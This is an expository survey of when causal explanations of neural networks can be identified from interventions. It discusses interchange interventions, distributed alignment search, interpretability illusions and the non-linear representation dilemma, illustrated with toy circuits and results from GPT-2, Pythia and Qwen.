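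An experimenter can distinguish two values of an internal wire only if the difference reaches the output. This requires a path from the wire to the output and suitable values on the side wires that feed into the path. For example, an AND gate with one side wire passes a difference along if the side wire is 1 and blocks it if the side wire is 0. Much of the effort of learning a circuit goes into finding side-wire values that let a difference reach the output.

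The 2006 paper gives efficient algorithms for identifying circuits in which each gate has a bounded number of inputs and the longest chain of gates grows only with the logarithm of the number of wires. For circuits of AND and OR gates with no limit on the length of the chain or the number of inputs to a gate, it proves that the number of experiments needed can grow exponentially. So being able to force every internal value doesn't guarantee that a manageable number of experiments will identify the circuit.

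Angluin and colleagues describe a circuit that can be explained in terms of people and acquaintances. Five wires each carry the name of one of 100 people. A signal passes through ten gates, one for each pair of those wires. Each gate lets the signal through only if its two people know each other, and otherwise outputs a fixed default. The signal's starting value therefore reaches the output only when all five people know one another. There are about 75 million groups of five, and possibly only one qualifies. An experimenter who never sets the wires to that group can't learn the starting value, however many other experiments they run. Angluin and colleagues use this circuit to argue that no efficient learning method is likely to exist for circuits with many possible values per wire and no restrictions on how the wires connect.

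Engineers face this problem when they reverse-engineer computer chips. *SAT-based Reverse Engineering of Gate-Level Schematics using Fault Injection and Probing* (2018) notes that observing a chip's inputs and outputs and probing its internal points may not be enough to determine its design uniquely. The method therefore also uses laser pulses to force errors at chosen points. Errors that change the output are perhaps the most informative, but other gates can mask an error before it reaches the output.

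Compared with the value injection setting, the investigator of a neural network has the advantage of being able to read every activation. But interchange interventions are more limited than value injection, which allows any value on any wire, because they can insert only values that the network produces on the tested inputs.

### Why perfect correlation defeats these methods

Many causal discovery methods infer the graph by checking which variables are independent. Two variables are independent if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if knowing one doesn't help predict the other once the third is known. Faithfulness is the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and not from the particular mechanisms.

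Particular mechanisms can easily violate the faithfulness assumption. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists exclusive-or mechanisms, causal paths that cancel each other, and deterministic relations. In an exclusive-or mechanism, for example, Z could be 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, and 0 otherwise. Knowing the result of only one coin doesn't change the probability that Z is 1, so testing variables only in pairs would lead to the wrong conclusion that neither coin is a cause of Z.

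Deterministic relations matter most here because they include perfect correlation. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) describes a chain where X causes Y and Y causes Z, and X determines Y without any noise. The PC algorithm, a standard method, starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes a link whenever the pair is conditionally independent given other variables. Once X is known, Y gives no further information about Z, so the algorithm removes the link between Y and Z. It also removes the link between X and Z, because X affects Z only through Y. The resulting graph shows no causes for Z, although Z depends on both X and Y.

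In *Inferring the Causal Decomposition under the Presence of Deterministic Relations*, Lemeire, Meganck and colleagues call two variables information equivalent with respect to a third if each alone helps to predict it, but neither adds anything once the other is known. They show that an arrow from either variable to the third then represents the data equally well. In the puzzle, X₁ and X₂ are information equivalent with respect to X₃, and no amount of data from (0,0) and (1,1) would change that.

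Lemeire and colleagues propose treating the simpler of the two candidate relations as more likely to be the direct one. They reason that if mechanisms are independent of one another, an indirect relation should usually be more complicated than the direct relations that compose it. On simulated data, the method's accuracy was 86% when the mechanisms were polynomials, but 51%, no better than chance, when they were quadratic functions and square roots, which can cancel each other out. The method is useful when variables determine each other through some curve, but it can't help when one variable is a copy of the other, because the two candidate relations are then equally simple. Lemeire and colleagues acknowledge that variables linked by an invertible linear function are indistinguishable and that an analyst could drop one of them from the data.

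Exact copies are an extreme case, but near-copies are common. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) predicts almost deterministic relations wherever variables are nearly indistinguishable, as with measurements at neighbouring points on a climate grid. The problem is more pervasive in a neural network because the input determines every activation exactly. Every pair of activations is therefore conditionally independent given the input, whether or not one causes the other. This leaves no reason to expect methods that only observe the network and rely on faithfulness to work.

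Interventions remove much of the need to assume faithfulness, because an investigator who can change one variable while holding everything else fixed doesn't have to infer the arrow from a pattern of independence. The relevant combinations of values must still occur, an assumption called positivity. Hauser and Bühlmann assume a strictly positive density, meaning that no combination of values has zero probability, so that the probability of each variable given its parents is always well defined. In the puzzle, the probability that X₃ is 1 when X₁ is 1 and X₂ is 0 is undefined, because no such cases occur and calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero. We can assign it any value without contradicting the data, which is the rule about unproduced combinations expressed in terms of probability.

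It also shows why randomising the inputs doesn't help if the input domain stays the same. Suppose the investigator chooses between (0,0) and (1,1) by tossing a coin. Both inputs are randomised and X₃ is recorded, so the design appears to meet the condition for X₁ and X₃ and for X₂ and X₃. But the theorems require the inputs to be randomised *independently*, and here one toss sets both. The experiment can show that something about the two inputs affects X₃, but not which input does.

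Positivity is a weak guarantee even when it holds. Suppose (1,0) and (0,1) are both possible but have a combined probability of one in a million. In theory, the mechanism is identifiable from unlimited data. But about 99.9% of samples of 1,000 inputs would contain neither combination, so the two variables would be perfectly correlated in those samples.

### Identifying a coarser model

When the available interventions can't separate two variables, they may still identify a model that treats the two as one. Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions*, develop this idea for systems whose hidden variables must be recovered from data. The data are pairs of observations, taken before and after a random, unknown intervention. Earlier work had shown that such pairs identify the hidden causal model if interventions can change each variable individually. Li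 and colleagues regard this condition as highly restrictive for many systems, so they allow interventions on arbitrary groups of variables. They give a framework for calculating how much of the model a given set of interventions identifies. In general, the interventions identify an abstraction, which describes the same system in less detail.

The two-input network is a simple example of the idea, although its variables are not hidden. If X₁ and X₂ only ever change together, we can replace them with a single variable P, which is 0 for (0,0) and 1 for (1,1). The model in which P sets X₃ and X₃ sets the output is correct, and the two tested inputs are enough to identify it. This model leaves out only the internal structure of P.

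How much this loses depends on how the model will be used. Xia and Bareinboim give the example of a study of diet and body mass that combines the carbohydrate, fat and protein in a meal into one variable, calories. The combined variable is adequate if only calories matter. But if fat has its own effect, two meals with the same calories can have different effects, and the combined model cannot represent the difference. Likewise, merging X₁ and X₂ into P is harmless, but only as long as the two inputs always agree.

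A related approach is to keep every detailed model that remains possible and look for questions that have the same answer in all of them. *Identifiability in Causal Abstractions* (Yvernes, Devijver and colleagues, 2025) treats an abstraction as a collection of causal graphs and studies when a causal question is identifiable within the collection. The four functions that fit the puzzle form a similar small collection, though of functions rather than graphs. All four output 1 when both inputs are 1, so that output is identifiable even though the mechanism is unknown. The output for X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 0 is not identifiable, because their outputs differ there.

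## Which interventions settle the question, and what they cost

To test a causal explanation, an investigator chooses which variables to set and which values to give them. In the two-input puzzle, the test intervened only on X₃, although it covered every value X₃ can have. Setting other variables exposes the error quickly. In a real network, where an activation can be any real number, the choice of values matters just as much, and unusual values can produce misleading results.

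### Setting other variables in the two-input network

The network copies X₁ to X₃ and X₃ to the output X₅, while X₂ reaches only X₄. The wrong explanation matches the chain Y₁, Y₂, Y₃ to X₂, X₃ and X₅. Three more experiments on the input (0,0) give these results:

| Experiment | Network state (X₁ to X₅) | Network state after translation | Prediction of the simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₂ set to 1 | (0,1,0,1,0) | (1,0,0) | (1,1,1) |
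| X₁ and X₂ both set to 1 | (1,1,1,1,1) | (1,1,1) | (1,1,1) |
| X₄ set to 1 | (0,0,0,1,0) | (0,0,0) | (0,0,0) |

Setting X₂ alone settles the question. Because X₂ is an input, this is the same as running the network on (0,1), where the wrong explanation fails.

If we treat X₁ and X₂ as one variable with the values (0,0) and (1,1), we cannot describe this experiment. We can then set Y₁ to 1 only by setting both inputs to 1, and the error remains.

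Setting X₄ requires no new input and no new value, since X₄ is already 1 on (1,1). The output doesn't change. Anyone who also knows that X₂ connects only to X₄ can conclude that X₂ has no effect on the output, which is enough to reject the explanation. But the abstraction condition doesn't require this experiment. The alignment leaves X₄ out, so the translated state is (0,0,0) and matches the simple model with or without the intervention.

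Requiring that the parts an alignment leaves out have no effect on the parts it includes would rule out the wrong alignment, but also many correct explanations. The wrong alignment leaves out X₁, and setting X₁ to 1 changes both X₃ and X₅. But models are simplified partly by leaving out intermediate steps that have effects. For example, a model with only two variables, in which X₁ determines X₅, is true of this network, yet it would fail because it leaves out X₃, which affects X₅.

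### When an action counts as an intervention

Whether X₁ and X₂ are one variable or two determines whether any experiment can count against the explanation. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) analyses this problem in general. It distinguishes actions, which someone performs in the world, from interventions, which are operations inside a model. A model makes testable predictions only once a rule specifies which actions count as which interventions.

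An invented dialogue in the paper shows what goes wrong without a rule for which actions count as interventions. Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B, and Sofia is sure that A causes B. She predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, A will keep its usual distribution. Omar does something that fixes B at 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. Omar tries another action, which fixes B at 5 and leaves A distributed as usual, and Sofia takes this as proof. But she counts an action as an intervention on B alone only if it gives the result she predicted, so she would have reached the same conclusion if B had caused A.

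Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under Sofia's rule, every model that fits the undisturbed data also passes every test by intervention. They then show that the rule is hard to avoid. Consider four requirements, each of which looks reasonable:

- An action that has exactly the effects the model predicts for an intervention counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted effects.
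- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the investigator is considering.
- An action that creates dependencies missing from the model's graph doesn't count as an intervention.

For actions that change the data, any rule that meets all four requirements is Sofia's rule.

To make a model testable, an investigator therefore has to give something up. One option is to treat every action as an intervention on a single variable, and another is to count only the simplest action that sets a variable. The paper's example is a model in which total cholesterol affects a heart disease score. In the stylised true process, each unit of LDL cholesterol raises the score by 2 and each unit of HDL lowers it by 1. For an action that raises average LDL, and therefore total cholesterol, by one unit, the model predicts an average score of 0.5, but the true average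 is 2. If the action counts as an intervention on total cholesterol, the model is false. Under Sofia's rule, the action does not count as one, so the result does not falsify the model.

Suppose someone defends the wrong explanation of the two-input network by denying that setting X₂ alone is an intervention on Y₁. If they first deny this after seeing the result, they are in Sofia's position. Denying it before the result is legitimate, but then the explanation is about the pair of inputs and no longer names X₂ as the cause.

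Distributed alignment search has some of the same circularity. On the pairs used for the search, swapping activations counts as intervening on the variable *because* the swap has the predicted effect. Success on those pairs is therefore much weaker evidence than performance on held-out pairs or failure to find a direction that works.

### What an investigator can do to a network

Sofia and Omar have difficulty partly because they can't see exactly what Omar's action did, whereas an investigator can see exactly what an intervention on a neural network did. People who study genes or an economy mostly have to work with the combinations of values that occur, and can rarely change one variable without disturbing others. In a network, an investigator can run an input that nobody has collected, overwrite one activation while leaving the rest of its layer alone, and read the weights. In the two-input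 network, the weights show that X₂ has no connection to X₃, which is enough to reject the wrong explanation. Reading the weights is less decisive in a large network, where most neurons have some route to the output and the existence of a route is weak evidence that it matters.

This freedom doesn't help when no meaningful input separates two variables. In a task called indirect object identification, the language model GPT-2 small can complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". An explanation might include a variable for whether the repeated name came first, or one for whether the other name came second. These always agree in a sentence with two names. An investigator could write a sentence with three names, but the algorithm under test makes no prediction for it, so the network's output couldn't be compared with anything.

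The investigator could still try to separate the two variables inside the network by finding a location for each and overwriting only one of them. This would put the network in a state that no sentence in the task produces, so its behaviour might not be evidence about how it normally works.

### Restricting values to those that inputs produce

In tests of input-restricted abstraction, investigators insert only values that inputs can produce. Sutter and colleagues define these values recursively. An investigator may set a part of the network to the value it takes on some input, or to the value it takes on an input while other permitted interventions are in place. In the network that adds three digits, the investigator may set the location for the sum of the first two to any activation that a pair of digits produces there. These activations cover sums from 0 to 18, so an activation that might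 stand for 40 is not permitted.

An algorithm is an input-restricted *distributed* abstraction of the network if it matches the network under all permitted interventions once an invertible transformation of each layer, such as a rotation, has put different variables in separate coordinates. According to Sutter and colleagues, one reason to restrict the values is that the full set of interventions can be hard to analyse. The restriction also lets the investigator find the correct answer for every test by running the algorithm on the same source input.

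X₂ takes the value 1 on (1,1), so this limit on values didn't hide the error in the puzzle. But in distributed alignment search as Sutter and colleagues describe it, the investigator intervenes only on the algorithm's intermediate variables, not on its inputs, and so would still not run the decisive experiment on X₂.

The restriction also doesn't keep the whole network in a state that some input produces, because it applies to each part separately. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show this with a geometric argument in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activations of two neurons, over all inputs of some class, fill a disc of radius 1 centred at (0,0). One input puts them at (1,0) and another at (0,1). Taking the first neuron's value from the first input and the second neuron's value from the other gives (1,1), which is outside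 the disc because it is about 1.41 from the centre. The general proof covers almost every shape, because only a box with sides parallel to the neurons' axes contains every such mixture of its own points.

The same thing happens in trained networks. Grant and colleagues examined three common intervention methods, including distributed alignment search on a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters. In each case, the intervention shifted the distribution of activations away from the natural one by more than the baseline difference between natural activations. They stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid or the resulting conclusions wrong.

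### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

An unnatural state matters if it activates a part of the network that normally does nothing. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give a minimal example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. Their network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs the third plus twice the second, so its output is x. On every input, the output comes from the third value alone. The first never affects the output, so they call it causally disconnected. The second could affect the output but is 0 on every input, so they call it dormant.

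With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, replacing the third hidden value with its source value changes (1,0,1) to (1,0,5), and the output becomes 5, as it should. An investigator could instead patch along the diagonal between the first two hidden values, moving the base activations to the source's position on that diagonal. The hidden values become (3,2,1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has exactly the predicted effect, although the third value, which alone determines the output in a normal run, hasn't changed. The two inputs differ along the diagonal only because of the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, and the patch transfers part of that difference to the second unit, which is normally dormant. The inserted position on the diagonal comes from a real input, so the intervention is input-restricted, but no input produces the state (3,2,1).

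Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the task with two names. They studied an MLP layer, a block of neurons that processes each position in the text separately, and used distributed alignment search to find a direction in its activations that seemed to encode the order of the names. Patching along this direction reduced the network's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds, by 46.7% on average. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the entire layer slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name. At least three quarters of the dimensions in the layer's activation space cannot affect its output, which leaves a lot of room for such directions. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

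The search was more successful in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The reduction there was 140.7%, enough to reverse the average preference. It was 127.5% without the part of the direction that the most relevant later components cannot read, and 123.6% when the researchers patched the whole stream. All information from earlier layers at that position passes through the residual stream, so none of it can bypass the patch.

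In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of distributed alignment search, object to the word "illusion". They regard these results as ordinary facts about representations spread over many neurons. They mainly argue that removing the disconnected part of a direction is a bad test because it also rejects the direction that everyone agrees is correct. In the three-unit network, the correct direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and a remainder of (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

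That figure depends on whether the remainder is rescaled. Makelov and colleagues define a patch using a vector of length 1, and the remainder is shorter than that. Rescaled to length 1, it gives 5, so the correct direction passes. (Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the problem worse, but working through the patch directly doesn't support this.) The rescaled test is no more useful here, though, because the misleading diagonal also gives 5. The network has only one output, so only one direction in its hidden layer matters, and every remainder points along it. Without rescaling, the diagonal gives 2.6, which is better than the correct direction. We therefore can't tell from the toy network whether the test is a good one. In GPT-2 small the layer has 768 outputs, so the comparison is not trivial in this way.

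Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between the correct and misleading directions is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden layer swaps their roles. They argue that in a real network, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components.

Wu and colleagues have a stronger point about the size of the effect in GPT-2. The 46.7% reduction rarely changed the network's answer. Interchange intervention accuracy was only 4.2%, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. In the residual stream it was 74.8%. They also note that if the probability of the correct name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log-odds measure would show a reduction of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues prefer that measure because several components often contribute to the same behaviour, and three components with effects of this size would together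 change the answer. The two groups got similar accuracies, so they disagree mainly about what counts as a successful intervention.

Makelov and colleagues also patched facts in a larger version of GPT-2, for instance to make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. These patches changed the answers, and the effect disappeared without the disconnected part. But each search used only one pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that a direction fitted to one pair fits a dummy algorithm that always returns the source's answer equally well, and that it probably wouldn't work for other facts. This criticism of the experiment seems right to me, but it also supports the wider worry that with so few inputs, an apparently perfect intervention can reveal very little about the mechanism.

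### Hidden pathways in larger models

Grant and colleagues call a divergence from natural activations harmless when the difference does not affect later layers, and pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway. A pernicious divergence can look ordinary. In their example, the score is the sum of three units, and a positive score means class A. The third unit is inactive on every natural input. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class B activation raises its score from 0 to 0.5. One natural class A input also scores 0.5, but the patched activation's score comes entirely from the third unit.

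This is a problem for someone who claims to have found how the network recognises class A, but not for someone who only wants to control the output. A patch can also seem harmless in one context and change the answer in another, and Grant and colleagues point out that nobody can check every context.

As a partial remedy, they train the alignment to keep patched activations close to natural ones that have the intended variable values. On a synthetic task, this cut their measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering interchange intervention accuracy, and the alignments worked better on classes left out of the search. They warn that a smaller divergence reduces the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it.

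Neither side of the GPT-2 dispute could check its interpretation against a known answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created known answers by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. In the simplest version, they added a unit that activates only when its input exceeds the highest value on any test prompt by some margin. The unit is therefore inactive on all the test prompts and doesn't change the model's answers. Switching the pathways off then shows which interventions depended on them.

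Distributed alignment search easily found the planted pathways. When the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81–100% of successful interventions on a task of choosing between "he" and "she" got most of their effect from the pathways. On a subject-verb agreement task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 small but 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B, the most affected of the four models. High interchange intervention accuracy was therefore no evidence about the model's normal mechanism. In GPT-2 small, penalising unnatural activity in later layers during the search reduced the share on the pronoun task from nearly all to under 5%.

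Measuring how far a patched activation lies from natural ones didn't reliably identify the bad interventions. On the pronoun task, two distance measures did worse than chance in every model, because interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did. Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much activations normally vary in each direction, gave inconsistent results. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' responses, uses this distance to flag suspicious patches, so a patch it doesn't flag could still work through the wrong mechanism.

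Liu and Chen had more success with a test of later layers. They restrict each later neuron to the range it has in natural runs with the same output, then measure how much of the decision disappears. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this test scored 0.82 to 1.00 at identifying successes that relied on neurons outside their normal range. The score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when planted pathways kept every neuron within its range and only the combination of values was unnatural. More elaborate versions of the test helped only in some cases.

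The planted pathways show that an intervention can succeed through the wrong mechanism, but they don't show how often this happens in unmodified models. In those models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. The main exception came when Liu and Chen repeated the search in Qwen2.5-7B, excluding the direction that the ordinary search had found and the main direction of variation in the activations. On subject–verb agreement, 49 of the 154 successes then relied on out-of-range activity. They call these only candidates for wrong mechanisms, because nobody knows the true mechanism. The low figure for standard interventions is also limited evidence, because in the models with planted pathways the same check caught at most 2.6% of the wrong-mechanism successes that involved only unnatural combinations, compared with 80–94% of those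 that involved out-of-range neurons.

### Predicting effects beyond the tested values

If a unit is active only above some threshold, tests below that threshold cannot detect it, so they cannot rule it out without an added assumption. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) gives impossibility results for causal models more generally, and concludes that when mechanisms are nonlinear, predictions outside the observed range of the variables require strong assumptions.

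Linearity is one such assumption. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) considers systems in which each perturbation shifts some hidden variables and the shifts add up. Researchers can then predict the effects of an untested perturbation if its shift is a linear combination of tested shifts, all measured from the same baseline.

Suppose we know that the output in the two-input puzzle is aX₁ + bX₂ for some fixed numbers a and b. Testing (0,0) and (1,1) shows only that a + b = 1. We can then predict an output of 2 for the untested input (2,2), but not the effect of changing X₂ alone, because no multiple of (1,1) changes one input without the other. Testing (0,1) as well shows that b is 0, so a is 1, and we can predict the output for every input.

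Some nonlinear mechanisms also allow extrapolation. In *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation* (2023), random variation adds to the effect of the intervention. If their sum covers a wide enough range, the variation already moves the system into the region an untested intervention would reach. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reviews several such results and notes that each guarantee holds only for systems with a specific structure.

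Neural networks often have a suitable structure only locally. A network of ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold and rise linearly above it, is exactly linear while the same units stay active. Grant and colleagues suggest comparing which units are active in patched and natural runs as a possible safeguard. GPT-2 uses smoother units and attention, which lack these sharp boundaries, so the check can only be approximate there.

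## How the choice of alignment adds to the ambiguity

In the two-input puzzle, someone chose an alignment and then tested it. Researchers studying a trained network usually search for the alignment and keep whichever one scores best. A wrong explanation can still pass because the inputs fail to separate it from the right one, as before, but now it can also pass because the search finds an alignment that makes it fit.

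### Counting the explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on logic gates so that they could search each network almost exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Apart from added noise, the network has only four possible inputs, so a test can include them all.

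They searched in two directions. In the circuit-first search, they went through the subnetworks, kept those that compute XOR on their own, and then looked for logic gates that describe the neurons in each one. In the algorithm-first search, they started from a formula for XOR, such as "A or B, but not both", and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate variables. A mapping is perfect if its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%, and minimal if no other perfect mapping extends it.

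The network contained 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The algorithm-first search tried only two formulas, but both fitted, with 159 perfect minimal mappings in total. Méloux and colleagues call most of these explanations incompatible, meaning that they involve different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in different places in the network.

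That definition is broad. For another XOR network of the same size, the appendix lists every formula that fitted. Four of the 56 candidates did, in 12 placements. The four form two pairs, and the formulas in each pair differ only in which value of an intermediate variable is called 0 and which 1. One pair computes XOR directly, and the other computes XOR and then combines it with "A or B", which doesn't change the result. The algorithm is therefore less ambiguous than the count suggests, but its location in the network is still ambiguous, since "A or B" could be in either of two neurons.

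### What four inputs leave open

The same network has 59 perfect circuits, and one of the sparsest has 24 interpretations. In some of these interpretations, the neurons in the first hidden layer compute NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1) and NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0). Two neurons in the next layer, P and Q, feed the output. P computes "NAND implies NOR" and Q computes "NAND but not NOR".

| Input | NAND | NOR | P | Q | Output |
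|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) or (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

P and Q are always opposites, so the output could be "not P", ignoring Q, or a copy of Q, ignoring P. It could also be "P implies Q" or "Q but not P". The appendix lists all four as valid. The earlier counting rule also gives four, because the inputs produce only two of the four combinations of P and Q, which leaves $2^{4-2}$ possible functions.

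This is the two-input puzzle inside a network, and more inputs can't resolve it because the test already includes all four. An investigator could resolve it with two interventions. Taking P from the run on (0,1) and Q from the run on (0,0) makes both 0, and taking P from (0,0) and Q from (0,1) makes both 1. Each of the four gates would give a different pair of outputs across the two interventions. The circuit-first search doesn't require this experiment, because it only checks that gates match the activations that inputs produce. This is probably one reason it finds so many more explanations than the algorithm-first search.

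Real-valued activations add another choice. Q has three levels of activation across the four inputs, and interpreting it requires choosing a threshold somewhere between them. With a threshold of 0.987, Q is "NAND but not NOR". With a threshold of 0.777, it can be read as either "NAND or NOR" or a copy of NAND, because these two differ only when NAND is 0 and NOR is 1, which no input can produce.

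### What spare capacity adds

A network with more neurons than it needs can contain several parts that can each perform the task. Méloux and colleagues varied the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five while keeping the same four inputs. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. These figures exclude networks in which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

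The number of inputs stayed the same, so it can't explain this growth. Training a network on several gates at once provides similar evidence. With three neurons per layer, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose from one to four, presumably because the network had less spare capacity for each gate. Beyond four gates, the change was no longer statistically significant.

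The two causes are hard to separate completely. Each additional neuron adds another place where a variable might be, and four inputs may not be enough to determine that neuron's gate. The experiments show that spare capacity greatly increases the ambiguity, but they don't show what share of the total it causes.

The appendices also vary what the networks saw in training:

- **Noisy inputs.** Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. The number of mappings in the algorithm-first search hardly changed (9.86 and 9.89).
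- **Uneven inputs.** When some of the four inputs were more common than others in training, the circuit-first search found more circuits and more interpretations overall, though fewer per circuit. The algorithm-first search showed no significant effect. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the fitted line predicts a negative number of circuits when all four inputs are equally common.
- **Longer training.** Training to a very low error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations.

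None of this measures the effect of testing an explanation on fewer inputs. The noise doesn't add a new logical case, because the correct answer for a noisy version of (1,0) is the same as for (1,0).

A larger network gives some evidence that the problem isn't limited to domains of four inputs. Méloux and colleagues trained it to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and searched only its last few layers, using the activations that the training images produced there. They found 3,209 valid circuits. The images vary a great deal, but the task needs only one distinction, so most of that variety may be lost before those layers.

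### Why an unrestricted alignment can fit any algorithm

These searches matched variables to neurons or groups of neurons. Distributed alignment search also allows rotations, and in principle an alignment could use any invertible function of a layer's activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues prove that with this much freedom, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, given five assumptions:

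- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one. This is true of text and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, there are activations that would make the network give each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
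- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, there is probability 1 that a transformer (the usual architecture for language models) with random weights satisfies the assumption that no layer loses information. They acknowledge that some networks can't produce every output, which would violate the third assumption.

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a network takes two binary inputs, p and q, and outputs p. Its hidden layer has two neurons. The first is 1 if p is 1 and −1 if p is 0, and the second is equal to q. The network outputs 1 if the first neuron is positive and 0 otherwise. A rival algorithm first computes a variable V, which is 1 if p and q differ and 0 if they match. It then outputs q if V is 0 and the opposite of q if V is 1. This algorithm also outputs p on every input, but nothing in the network computes V.

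To make the rival algorithm fit, we number the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) from 1 to 4. The alignment maps the hidden state for input 1 to the pair (1,1), the state for input 2 to (2,2), and so on. Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so we can assign the first coordinate to V and read V from it alone.

An interchange intervention on V takes the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base. With (0,0) as the base and (0,1) as the source, the result is (2,1). No input produces this pair, so we can translate it back into any unused hidden state. The rival algorithm predicts an output of 1, because V is 1 in the source and flips the base's q from 0 to 1. We therefore choose a state whose first neuron is positive, such as (5,0). The network then outputs 1, as predicted, even though p is 0 in both inputs.

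We can choose a suitable hidden state for each of the 12 mixed pairs like this one, which makes the IIA 100% over all 16 combinations of base and source. The general proof does the same thing layer by layer. There are always enough hidden states, because a list of inputs uses only countably many of them, while uncountably many states produce each output.

In effect, the alignment contains a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. Limiting interventions to values that inputs produce doesn't prevent this, because each coordinate comes from a real input. If every algorithm that solves the task can pass, passing shows only that the network solves the task, which the investigator could have learned without looking inside it.

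### High scores on untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable alignment exists, but not that a search will find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained alignments of different complexity. The simplest used individual neurons, the next used linear maps equivalent to rotations, and the most flexible used an invertible neural network.

One task was to compare two pairs, as Geiger and colleagues' hand-built network does, but with vectors instead of shapes. In a trained network with three hidden layers, linear alignments did much worse in the third layer than in the first two. An investigator might conclude that the two equality variables are mainly in the earlier layers. Non-linear alignments scored nearly perfectly in every layer, so they gave no such evidence about location. They also reached over 80% IIA on networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.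 These networks can't do the task, so the result goes beyond what the theorem covers.

In a related experiment, Sutter and colleagues used networks whose algorithms were known. The task has two natural algorithms, one that computes two ANDs and joins them with OR, and one that computes an OR and joins it to a third condition with AND. They trained two networks, one to use each algorithm in its second layer. With linear alignments in that layer, the algorithm a network was trained to use scored nearly perfectly, while the other scored only about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. With non-linear alignments, both algorithms scored nearly perfectly on both networks.

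The number of base and source pairs used in the search also matters. In the equality task, one candidate algorithm stored a copy of the first vector, and no alignment for it scored much above 50% on held-out data. When the search used only 1,000 pairs, a non-linear alignment scored over 99% on those pairs. With 1.28 million pairs, it never scored above 55%, even on the pairs used for the search. Sutter and colleagues think the alignment network was too small to fit the complicated function that the larger set required. So a flexible alignment can fit a small set of pairs almost perfectly and still fail on new pairs.

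The largest experiments tested models from Pythia, a family of openly available language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was indirect object identification, the two-name task from the GPT-2 experiments. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear alignments scored nearly perfectly on randomly initialised models of every size. The alignments scored somewhat worse on the two smaller models after training.

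The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex alignment had a nearly perfect score throughout, even before training. Simpler non-linear alignments reached perfect scores only later in training, and linear alignments came close only in the fully trained model. We can therefore learn something about the network from the complexity needed for a good score that we can't learn from the best score alone.

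### Testing the alignment on new names

In the main Pythia experiment, the search data and the test data used the same names but had no sentences in common. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model with completely different names in the two sets. They could no longer find an alignment that worked for the randomly initialised model. For the trained model, the non-linear alignment still worked perfectly and the linear one reasonably well.

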